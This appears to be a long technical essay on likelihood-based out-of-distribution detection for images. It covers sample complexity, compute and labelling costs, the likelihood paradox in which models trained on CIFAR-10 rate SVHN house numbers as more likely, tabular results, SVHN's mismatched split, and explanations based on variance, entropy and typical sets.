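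According to *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online lecture notes, a density estimate that takes 100 examples in one dimension takes 631 in three dimensions, 10,000 in six and 63,096 in eight to reach the same accuracy. By that standard, the CIFAR-10 training set is too small for eight variables. Balakrishnan (2016), in *Lecture 19*, makes the weaker assumption that the density has a bounded slope. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared error of 0.1 then takes 32 examples in one dimension and a million in ten.

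Extra smoothness helps, but not enough to offset the number of dimensions. If the density has β bounded derivatives instead of two, the exponent becomes −2β/(2β+d). Matching the one-dimensional, two-derivative rate in 3,072 dimensions would require β = 6,144. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) lets d grow with the training set size n, and finds that kernel estimates converge on the true density only if d grows slightly more slowly than log n. For n = 50,000, log n is about 11, compared with 3,072 dimensions.

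### Why real models manage with less

The lower bound applies to the hardest density in the class to estimate, and the density of photographs is easier than that. Almost every combination of 3,072 pixel values looks like static. Those that look like photographs differ from one another in comparatively few ways, such as pose, shape and lighting. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of independent directions in which they vary around a typical example.

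*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. For ImageNet photographs, the estimates were between 26 and 43, although each image has 150,528 pixel values. In the paper's experiments, the number of training examples a classifier needed closely followed the intrinsic dimension of the data, while the number of pixels had little effect.

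The ImageNet figures may be much too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later work found that this kind of estimate falls severely short. Estimates based on a diffusion model's score give 66 dimensions for handwritten 1s and 152 for handwritten 9s, and these images are far simpler than ImageNet photographs.

A good deal of theory now covers whether diffusion models can exploit a low intrinsic dimension. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, proved that these models nearly reach the minimax rate for smooth densities, and extended the theory to low-dimensional data. Many later proofs assumed that the density stays above some positive level wherever there are data. That rules out well-separated clusters, so these proofs may not cover image datasets, whose classes may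 well form such clusters.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, remove that assumption. They suppose that the data lie on several flat subspaces, each with at most k dimensions. For one subspace, the score of the noisy data splits into a part that points straight back to the subspace, which has a known formula, and a part that runs along it. Only the second part requires estimating an unknown distribution, which is a k-dimensional problem. To generate samples with an error of ε, the model needs on the order of ε^(−k) training examples, or ε^(−2) if k is below 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent does not depend on the number of pixels. The proof uses a kernel-based estimate of the score, which Wu and Cai describe as a theoretical device and not as a replacement for a neural network.

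*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) does cover neural networks, provided the developer chooses their size and settings suitably. The error falls roughly as n^(−1/k), where k is now a more general measure of intrinsic dimension, and the data need not lie on subspaces or have a smooth density.

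Chakraborty and colleagues also trained diffusion models on pictures whose intrinsic dimension they had capped. They made the pictures with a pretrained image generator, which normally turns 128 random numbers into a picture, and set all but 10 or all but 100 of those numbers to zero. Each training set had 1,000 to 10,000 pictures. The models trained on 10-dimensional pictures generated images that were consistently closer to held-out ones than the models trained on 100-dimensional pictures did, and the gap widened slightly as the training set grew. But they measured closeness with only 256 generated images per test, and pictures made from 10 numbers are also less varied, so some of the gap may come from the measure itself.

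An error of n^(−1/k) halves only when n grows by a factor of 2ᵏ. Even at the lowest estimate for ImageNet, k = 26, that factor is about 67 million, so real models must be benefiting from further structure that these theorems don't capture.

The theorems of Wu and Cai and of Chakraborty and colleagues also bound the wrong quantity for a detector. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance you would have to move probability to turn the model's distribution into the true one. A model can do well by this measure and still give poor likelihoods. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the model has learned the same Gaussian shifted by 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but the model's log-likelihood at the true centre is too low by 50 natural-log units. Such a shift would be invisible in generated images, but it could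 change whether a detector with a fixed threshold flags an input.

### What a detector can do without

A detector doesn't need an accurate estimate of the whole density. The CMU notes call it "hopeless" to estimate a high-dimensional density precisely and suggest settling for any estimate that finds the regions holding most of the probability. One option is to fix the bump width h and estimate the resulting blurred density. The error then shrinks at about 1/√n in any number of dimensions, but the variance contains the constant factor 1/hᵈ, which is enormous in high dimensions unless the bumps are wide.

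The false-alarm rate is easier to control than the error in the density estimate. CMU describes a threshold that passes at least 95% of new ID inputs, on average, however bad the estimate is. With 999 training examples, you sort their estimated densities and take the fiftieth lowest. Each training example raises the estimate at its own position, so you then subtract the amount that one example adds there.

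Too little training data then causes the detector to miss OOD inputs. In high dimensions, training examples are so far apart that each one's estimated density comes almost entirely from its own bump. Subtracting that bump leaves a threshold near zero, so the detector accepts almost every input. The guarantee on false alarms still holds because the detector rejects almost nothing.

### Whether classification is the easier problem

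Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, argued that you should never solve a more general problem as a step towards the one you have. Modelling the density of each class is more general than classification, because if you know p(x|y) and p(y) for every class, Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities.

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

You can't recover the densities from the class probabilities, because any factor that is the same for every class cancels from the fraction. A classifier therefore doesn't have to learn that factor. If cats and dogs appear equally often on the same carpets, a cat-and-dog classifier can ignore the carpets, but a density model has to learn what they look like.

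A label that picks one of ten equally common classes carries 3.3 bits of information. A CIFAR-10 image carries 9,216 bits at 3.00 bits per dimension, and a density model is trained to predict all of them.

*Discriminative learning can succeed where generative learning fails* supports Vapnik's argument with a theorem. It constructs a learning problem that an algorithm can solve by finding a classifier that fits all the training data, but no algorithm can solve by modelling each class separately.

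The advantage does not hold at every sample size. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression, which models p(y|x) directly, with naive Bayes, a crude density model that estimates p(x|y) by treating the input values as independent within each class. Logistic regression had the lower error with enough data. But naive Bayes could get close to its own, higher final error with far fewer training examples, so it could be the better choice when data were scarce.

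The more serious limit is that Vapnik's argument concerns classification, not OOD detection. If an input is a million times less likely than usual under every class, that factor cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Training a network only to classify therefore doesn't directly reward learning where the training data end, which is the information OOD detection requires. Classifier-based detectors work to the extent that the network learns something about this anyway.

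Under Vapnik's principle, a detector should preferably learn a region rather than a density. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) did this in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. Their method looks for a simple region of the input space such that a new ID input falls outside it with a probability chosen in advance, say 5%. It learns a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside, and it can work even where the data have no well-defined density. A likelihood detector with a fixed threshold also uses only a region, so in Vapnik's terms it has solved a more general problem than it needed to. However, it can also rank inputs by how unusual they are, and the operator can move the threshold without refitting the model.

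### Training compute

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) shows how little compute it can take to train a classifier. On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, Jordan trained a small network to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds. A larger network reached 95% in 10.4 seconds, and a still larger one reached 96% in 46.3 seconds. The 96% network took 20 times as many arithmetic operations to train as the 94% one. Jordan puts an ordinary training run of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at about five minutes.

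A model of raw images needs more computation at every step. Jordan's network shrinks its internal maps of the image from 31 by 31 positions to 3 by 3, so its later layers need little computation, and it outputs ten numbers. A normalizing flow can't discard any information because it has to stay invertible. A PixelCNN outputs 786,432 numbers for an image of the same size. A diffusion model has to output a full-size image and learn to do so at every noise level.

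These differences make it very likely that density models of raw images take more compute to train, but they don't determine how much more. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), whose detector computes its score from a diffusion model, lists the expense of training that model as a limitation of its method but gives no figure. For scale, a density model that trained for one day on a single A100 would use as much GPU time as 288 ordinary ResNet-18 runs, or about 26,000 of Jordan's fastest runs.

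The second ratio would be unfair to the density model. Jordan's record follows years of competition on this exact task. The winner of a contest that ran from 2017 to 2020 needed 10 seconds on eight GPUs of an earlier generation, and the previous record on one A100, from 2023, was 6.3 seconds. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of 2011 used 26 times as many operations as Jordan's fastest method and reached only 80.5% accuracy. Few density models have had this kind of attention. Comparing the training times of a 2018 flow and a 2024 classifier would measure six years of general progress as well as the difference between the two tasks.

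Some density models take little compute to train. Fitting a single Gaussian takes little more than one pass through the data to compute a mean and a covariance matrix. Small diffusion models can also be trained on modest equipment. Chakraborty and colleagues trained 60 of them on a single GPU, one for each combination of ten training-set sizes, two intrinsic dimensions and three kinds of picture. Their images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and each model went through at most 10,000 of them 50 times, for a total of about half a million image presentations, nearly the same as in Jordan's fastest run. Training on a classifier's features instead of pixels takes even less compute, and one diffusion model of this kind trained in 12 minutes.

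### Compute per scored input

An operator trains the model once but has to run it on every input. Javid and colleagues timed six detectors that score an image by how a diffusion model denoises it, running one image at a time on a single A100. The last column shows each time multiplied by 10,000, the number of images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Detector | Function evaluations per image | Seconds per image | Time for 10,000 images |
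|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 22 days |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 26 hours |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10 hours |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 48 minutes |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 47 minutes |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 25 minutes |

The number of function evaluations doesn't reliably predict how long detection takes. DUO makes nearly 20 times as many evaluations as DiffPath but finishes in the same time. Most of DUO's evaluations are independent, so the GPU can run them in parallel, while each of DiffPath's depends on the result of the previous one. This advantage would shrink on a GPU already busy with other inputs, because DUO's evaluations would have to share the hardware.

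A classifier-based score such as the maximum softmax probability takes a single function evaluation, which the classifier performs anyway. The 3.29 seconds in Jordan's experiment are an upper limit on the time this takes, because they include training the classifier and running it on six slightly shifted or mirrored versions of each of the 10,000 test images. DDPM-OOD takes longer to score one image than Jordan's classifier takes for the training and all 60,000 passes.

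On these figures, DUO takes at least 850 times as long as the classifier to run through the test set. Much of that ratio comes from the measurement conditions, since Jordan's network is very small and processes images in large batches. Counting function evaluations is fairer, and by that count these detectors do 10 to 10,000 times as much computation as a classifier of the same size.

Whether these speeds are acceptable depends on the application. A car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 0.033 seconds to process each one, and even GEPC takes more than four times that long on this hardware. For a medical scan that a doctor will read an hour later, a delay of 0.28 seconds doesn't matter. Even when the delay is acceptable, the number of images can be a problem. At the measured speeds, processing a million images a day would keep just over three A100s busy around the clock with DUO,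 and about 2,200 with LMD.

None of these six detectors simply applies a threshold to log p(x), which can take much less computation. A normalizing flow built from coupling layers, a PixelCNN and an energy-based model each need one function evaluation, as a classifier does, although usually of a larger network. A variational autoencoder needs one pass through each of its two networks to compute the basic bound on the likelihood. A diffusion model needs much more computation because it runs its network at every step of the solver. A kernel density estimate has no network to run, but comparing one image with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 150 million subtractions. Density-based detection is therefore slow with diffusion models but mostly not with flows.

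### Engineering effort

When Yang and colleagues call generative models hard to train and optimize, they mean engineers' time as much as compute. The work is difficult partly because mistakes are hard to notice. A bug usually gives a classifier poor accuracy, but it can give a density model an excellent likelihood, as happens when somebody forgets to dequantize the pixel values.

Even the simplest estimators have such problems. Developers usually choose the bump width of a kernel density estimate by cross-validation, which leaves out each training example in turn and checks the estimate against it. According to the CMU notes, if the dataset contains exact duplicates, cross-validation chooses a width of zero, because the copy that remains in the training set makes an infinitely narrow bump fit the left-out example perfectly. The same thing happens when the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional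 surface, where the density is infinite. The structure that lets models learn images from so few examples therefore makes the images' density harder to define, and a developer has to blur the data slightly before the likelihood means anything.

Detectors built on a generative model add their own settings. For DUO, the developer has to choose a layer of the network, several noise levels, the number and size of the test perturbations, and the weight given to each of two scores. Javid and colleagues select the layer, noise levels and weight automatically from ID data, and report that the results change little when they vary most of the remaining settings. The maximum softmax probability has only one setting, the threshold.

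### Labels and models that already exist

Jordan's figure of 3.29 seconds doesn't include the time people spent labelling the 50,000 training images. At five seconds per label, that would be 69 hours of work. If a specialist had to spend five minutes on each image, as might happen with medical scans, it would be about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. Even a week of GPU time would probably cost much less than that. A density-based detector needs none of these labels, though somebody still has to check that the training images are all ID.

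Labelling adds to the cost of detection only if the labels weren't already needed for something else. An operator protecting an existing classifier already has the labels and the trained network, and can use its softmax score without further training. A density model would be a second network to train, store and run. The density model has the advantage when the operator has no classifier and would have to label a large archive of images to train one. An example is a factory that has photographed thousands of non-defective parts and never sorted them into types.

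It reverses again where a generative model of the ID data already exists, because DUO adds no training to such a model. DUO needs only a held-out set of ID images to choose its settings and put its two scores on a common scale, and after that it adds the 0.28 seconds per image. However, the existing model must have learned the right distribution, and a general-purpose image generator has learned a far broader one than, say, that of chest X-rays from one hospital. Javid and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt large pretrained diffusion models with only light calibration on ID data. If that works, most operators would no longer have to train a diffusion model themselves, but every input would still require the additional function evaluations.

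## Testing whether low likelihood marks unfamiliar inputs

A density model is useful for out-of-distribution detection only if it gives unfamiliar inputs low likelihoods. To test this, you fit the model to one dataset and check whether images from a second dataset get lower likelihoods than held-out test images from the first. Nalisnick and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on three kinds of generative model. All three gave higher likelihoods to images from a dataset they weren't trained on than to their own training data, a result now known as the likelihood paradox.

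### The Glow experiment

The main model was Glow, a normalizing flow with affine coupling layers, in a version small enough to fit on one GPU. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and used Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of digits cropped from street photographs, as the OOD images. They trained another copy on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and used MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, as the OOD images. The scores are averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

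| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from the OOD dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| A single constant shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The CIFAR-10 model encodes house numbers in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 test images. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, this gives house numbers the higher log-likelihood by about 3,302 bits, or 2,290 nats (natural-logarithm units). The gap between training and test photographs is only 240 bits. For the FashionMNIST model, whose images have 784 pixels, handwritten digits have the higher log-likelihood by 882 bits, or about 611 nats.

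A few extreme images could distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms of the log-likelihoods. The whole SVHN histogram was shifted towards higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 histogram. A Glow model trained on SVHN's house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for them, and the CIFAR-10 model did almost as well.

The last two rows of the table show that the likelihood does carry some information. The CIFAR-10 model needed 15.773 bits per dimension to encode random pixels, nearly twice the 8 bits that uniform guessing would need. A plain grey image got a higher likelihood than the average for any of the datasets. A detector built on this model would catch a broken camera that sends static but miss one that sends a blank grey frame.

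The paradox also appeared with larger and more varied training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the faces. One trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs to CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes) than to ImageNet images. The gap was large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

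The detector works as intended when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. Someone who tested only in this direction would conclude that the method was sound.

Real NVP, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder produced the same reversal as Glow, although they compute or approximate the likelihood in different ways. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Choi and Jang had independently found the same result for Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

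Three obvious fixes made no real difference:

- Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different random starting weights left the histograms nearly unchanged.
- Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training and the two curves never crossed.
- Removing the varying volume term from the flow did not remove the paradox either.

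The third fix had looked promising because SVHN's higher log-likelihood came entirely from the log-determinant. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them, so that the determinant is the same for every input. SVHN still received a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images, which they traced to the variance of the pixel values.

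### Do newer models pass the test?

Generative models have improved a great deal since 2018, so the failure could have been a weakness of early architectures. Three sets of results from 2026 can be compared on the same pairs of datasets. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, repeated the test with Glow. *The Signal in the Noise* used flow-matching models, and Javid and colleagues included the likelihood of a diffusion model among their baselines. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood score.

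| Training data | OOD data | Glow (Kim and colleagues) | Flow matching (*The Signal in the Noise*) | Diffusion (Javid and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.072 | 0.105 | 0.545 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.179 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.509 | 0.496 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.507 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.635 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.636 |

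Glow and flow matching differ by less than 0.04 on every pair, even though Glow is a stack of coupling layers from 2018 and flow matching solves a differential equation with a much more powerful network. The paradox is therefore unlikely to come from a flaw in one architecture.

The diffusion results don't show the reversal on the first two pairs, but they also lose most of the success on the last two. The AUROC averaged 0.584 over all 12 pairs that Javid and colleagues tested, so this likelihood was mostly uninformative rather than reversed. A diffusion model's likelihood can be computed with the same kind of integral as a flow-matching model's, so the difference may lie in the networks, the training or the way each group estimated the likelihood. A published AUROC for a diffusion model's likelihood may therefore be a poor predictor of the AUROC from another implementation.

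Flagging inputs with high likelihood instead of low would raise the AUROC in the first row of the flow-matching column from 0.105 to 0.895, but lower it in the fifth from 0.980 to 0.020. The reversed rule would fail even for a single model. *The Signal in the Noise* also scored CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, all of them covariate shifts. The AUROC was 1.00 for Gaussian noise but 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast, so flagging high likelihoods would catch most of the blurred images but miss every noisy one.

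High-resolution diffusion models also assign higher likelihoods to images with little detail. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes an algorithm that steers a diffusion model towards images of especially high likelihood. The resulting images had much higher likelihoods than the model's ordinary samples, but they were blurry or looked like cartoons, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

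### Why tabular data mostly escapes

Many detectors work on tables of measurements instead of images, and the plain likelihood does well on such data. Kim and colleagues tested it on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly-detection problems. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 columns. For each dataset, they trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows, then scored the other half together with all the anomalies. The flow's coupling layers only shift values, as in the modified Glow.

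The flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods compared. The next best, a neural network method called DRL, had 0.836. Each method used the same configuration on every dataset, chosen for its average AUROC on those datasets, so all the averages are somewhat optimistic.

The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 competing methods also scored below 0.5 on yeast, so it seems to be hard for detectors in general. Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC should count as the paradox only if comparable methods do much better. None of the datasets meets their formal criterion, which requires that most competitors beat the flow and that all of those wins exceed a set margin.

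This criterion is very lenient, because a dataset passes if just one competitor beats the flow, however narrowly. On yeast, the narrowest win over the flow was 0.0002. But the conclusion also holds under a stricter criterion, since no competitor beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset. The corresponding margin for Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is more than 0.8.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of tables. The first is that they have fewer dimensions. The temperature sensor shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose a fault leaves the mean reading at 20 degrees but reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1.6. The faulty readings tend to lie closer to the peak of the density, so even a perfect model of the normal readings has an AUROC of only 0.43. With ten independent sensors that all have this fault, the AUROC of the total log-likelihood is 0.25,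 and with a hundred it is about 0.01. Each sensor adds the same small amount to the average gap in log-likelihood between faulty and normal readings, and this gap grows faster than the random variation.

The paper's theorem is a similar result for distributions in general. If the normal data are sufficiently more varied than the anomalies, even a nearly perfect model can rate the anomalies as more likely than the normal data, by an amount that may grow in proportion to the number of variables. To test this, Kim and colleagues compressed images to fewer numbers before fitting a flow. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.08 with 1,024 numbers per image and 0.35 with 30. With the roles reversed, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Fewer dimensions weakened the effect in both directions, as the theory predicts.

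The evidence for this explanation is weaker on real tables, where having many columns evidently isn't enough to produce the paradox. InternetAds, the widest dataset in ADBench, has 1,555 columns, and the flow still had an AUROC of 0.875 on it. Reducing the columns to combined variables lowered the AUROC, to 0.818 with 500 variables and 0.858 with 450.

The second property is that columns in a table are less strongly related to one another than neighbouring pixels are. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing a dataset's intrinsic dimension by its number of variables. The ratio is at most 0.02 for four standard image datasets, but between 0.39 and 0.81 for the four tabular datasets they list as examples. They also note that of the 28 datasets where the flow did not finish in the top two, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. This figure counts as evidence only if it is clearly higher than the share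 among the other 19 datasets.

A new table won't necessarily have either property. Genomic data, for example, can have tens of thousands of closely related columns, and Kim and colleagues exclude such data from their conclusion. They also found a failure that their theory does not predict. When artificial normal and anomalous data came from Gaussians with different means but the same spread, the flow's AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions rose into the thousands. Replacing the activation function in the flow's networks fixed the problem, so network design can matter as well as the data.

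### SVHN's training and test sets differ

SVHN appears in much of the evidence about the paradox, and it has a defect that affects likelihoods. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that its official training and test sets don't follow the same distribution. They compared random subsets of 10,000 images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a pretrained classifier. The FID was 3.3 between two subsets of the SVHN training set and 16.7 between a training subset and a test subset. For CIFAR-10, both figures were 5.2.

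SVHN's test set seems to cover the same kinds of image as its training set, but with a larger share of easy ones. A diffusion model and a variational autoencoder trained on SVHN both gave the test set a higher likelihood than the training set, whereas slight overfitting should produce the opposite. Xiao and colleagues merged the two sets, shuffled them and split them again at the original sizes. With this version, SVHN-Remix, the training set had the slightly higher likelihood, as expected. Correcting the split barely changes a classifier's loss on the test set, which may be why nobody had noticed the problem.

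If SVHN is the ID dataset, its easy test images get high likelihoods, which inflates the AUROC. A threshold set at the 5% quantile of held-out training images will also flag fewer than 5% of the test images, so the false-alarm rate looks too low. If SVHN is the OOD dataset, the easy images probably make the paradox look worse. Both Nalisnick and colleagues and *The Signal in the Noise* used the official test set, so the extreme values in the table above may be somewhat exaggerated. But the mismatch can't explain the paradox itself, which also occurs with FashionMNIST and MNIST.

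### A checklist for a new detector

Four checks would have exposed most of these failures before anyone relied on the score.

1. Plot the histograms of the ID and OOD scores together. An AUROC near 0.5 can mean that the two histograms coincide, or that the OOD scores form a narrow peak in the middle of the ID ones, and only the plot shows which. Adding the ID training scores reveals both overfitting and a mismatch like the one in SVHN.
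2. Score some constant images and some random noise. This takes almost no time and needs no second dataset. If a blank image gets a higher likelihood than nearly all the ID test data, a low threshold will not catch inputs that are unusually plain. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) includes constant images among its OOD tests, next to SVHN.
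3. Swap the ID and OOD datasets. This is the most expensive check because it requires a second model, which took about 20 hours on one GPU for *The Signal in the Noise*. If detection works in only one direction, the score is responding to some difference between the datasets other than which one the model has seen.
4. Use several OOD datasets, including some that are plainer than the training data, and prepare them all in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) scored images by the training loss of a diffusion model for ImageNet, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score worked reasonably well on the nature photographs of iNaturalist but failed badly on a set of textures. Preparation matters because enlarging small images blurs them, and a detector may respond to the blur. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a detector whose AUROC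 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images had been enlarged and 0.502 when the larger ones had been reduced.

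## Why an unfamiliar input can score a high likelihood

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs, but it never generates a house number. An explanation of the likelihood paradox has to account for both facts, and for why the failure appears when the OOD images are plainer than the training images but not when they are more complex. Researchers have offered six main explanations that overlap a good deal, but they disagree on whether a perfect model of the training data would fail too. If it would, better density models can't solve the problem.

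### Variance

Plain images vary less around their average than detailed ones do. To show why this matters, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the model's log-density, log p, around a point x₀ by its value, slope and curvature there. Let P be the distribution of the ID data and Q that of the OOD data. If both have their mean at x₀, the value and slope terms cancel, and the average gap in log-likelihood is

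E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( C (Σ_Q − Σ_P) )

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the trace. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so C is negative. If the OOD data also vary less, the right-hand side is positive and the OOD data get the higher likelihood.

The formula is exact for a Gaussian model. The faulty temperature sensor's readings keep their mean of 20 degrees, but their standard deviation drops from 2 to 1.6. The second derivative of the log-density is −1/4 and the variance changes by −1.44, so the faulty readings score 0.18 nats higher on average than the normal ones. With 100 such sensors, the gap is 18 nats.

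Nalisnick and colleagues applied the formula to the version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values. They scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and added up the variance of each colour channel over all pixel positions. The totals for the three channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, but only 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The predicted gap in favour of SVHN is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

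where σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian and the α's depend on the learned weights. Squares are never negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever weights the training finds. That fits the failure of ensembles and early stopping to remove the paradox. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

Two checks supported this account. Among the colour datasets compared, ImageNet has the highest variance and SVHN the lowest, and a model trained on ImageNet gave SVHN the highest likelihood. Moving pixel values towards middle grey, which shrinks the variance, also raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

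Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near x₀, and it assumes equal means, although some average pixel values differ between the two datasets by more than 30 levels out of 256. A later experiment suggests that total variance is also the wrong quantity to measure. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation just over 0.01 to the SVHN images brought the AUROC of an ordinary Glow model close to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise adds only about 0.1 to each channel's total variance of around 50, so SVHN's variance stays well below CIFAR-10's.

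The general formula is compatible with this result, because it weights the variance in each direction by the curvature in that direction. Neighbouring pixels in photographs nearly match, so the density falls off steeply in directions that make them differ. Even faint noise adds variance in those directions.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, replace variance with entropy and need no approximation. The entropy of P is H(P) = −E_P[log P(x)], the average negative log-density of its own samples, and it is larger the more spread out the distribution is. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model p is

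KL(P‖p) = E_P[log P(x) − log p(x)] = −H(P) − E_P[log p(x)]

Rearranging gives the average log-likelihood of the ID data, and the same steps work for Q.

E_P[log p(x)] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p)
E_Q[log p(x)] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p)

A detector that flags low-likelihood inputs works on average only when this difference is positive. Training reduces KL(P‖p), which is zero for a perfect model, but can't change either entropy. Even a perfect model fails on average when H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖p). For the faulty sensor, the entropy gap is ln(2/1.6) = 0.223 nats and KL(Q‖p) is 0.043 nats, so the difference is −0.18 nats, which matches the variance formula.

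The Glow results give a rough idea of how large the entropy and divergence terms are for images, since a bits-per-dimension figure is their sum divided by the number of dimensions. SVHN images need 0.33 more bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model than under their own. CIFAR-10 images need 1.41 more bits per dimension under their own model than SVHN images need under theirs. Because the second difference is much larger, the CIFAR-10 model gives SVHN images a higher likelihood, on average, than CIFAR-10 images.

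At least 0.46 of the 1.41 bits comes from poor fit rather than entropy, because the best network in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* encodes CIFAR-10 in 0.46 fewer bits than Glow. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments of their own. They wanted to compare the entropy and divergence terms in future work, but noted that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

A failure on average doesn't have to mean a failure on most inputs. Let μ be the average amount by which an OOD input outscores an ID input, and σ² the sum of the variances of their log-likelihoods. If μ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

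P(OOD input scores higher) ≥ 1 − σ²/μ²

The left-hand side is one minus the AUROC, so the AUROC is at most σ²/μ². For 100 faulty sensors, μ is 18 and σ² is 70, so the AUROC is at most 0.22. The bound is loose, since the true AUROC is about 0.01, but it shows that a large entropy gap and scores that vary little are enough to make the detector fail on most pairs of inputs.

### Typical sets

In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be far from nearly all of its samples. Consider a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its density is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each with a mean of 1. The sum is therefore close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78, and the distance is close to √3072 ≈ 55.

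In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the origin is r²/2 lower than at the origin. The log-density at the origin is therefore about 1,536 nats higher than at an ordinary sample, while the standard deviation of the samples' own log-likelihoods is only 39 nats. Yet samples almost never land near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², and the chance that a sample falls within half the usual distance from the origin is less than e⁻⁹⁷⁷.

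The typical set of a distribution consists of the points, or sequences of points, whose average log-density is close to −H(P), the average for the whole distribution. It holds nearly all the probability but leaves out the peak. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) recount in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this led Nalisnick and colleagues to suggest testing whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. On this view, house numbers are to CIFAR-10 what the origin is to the Gaussian, because they have a high density but lie in a region so small that the model never samples from it.

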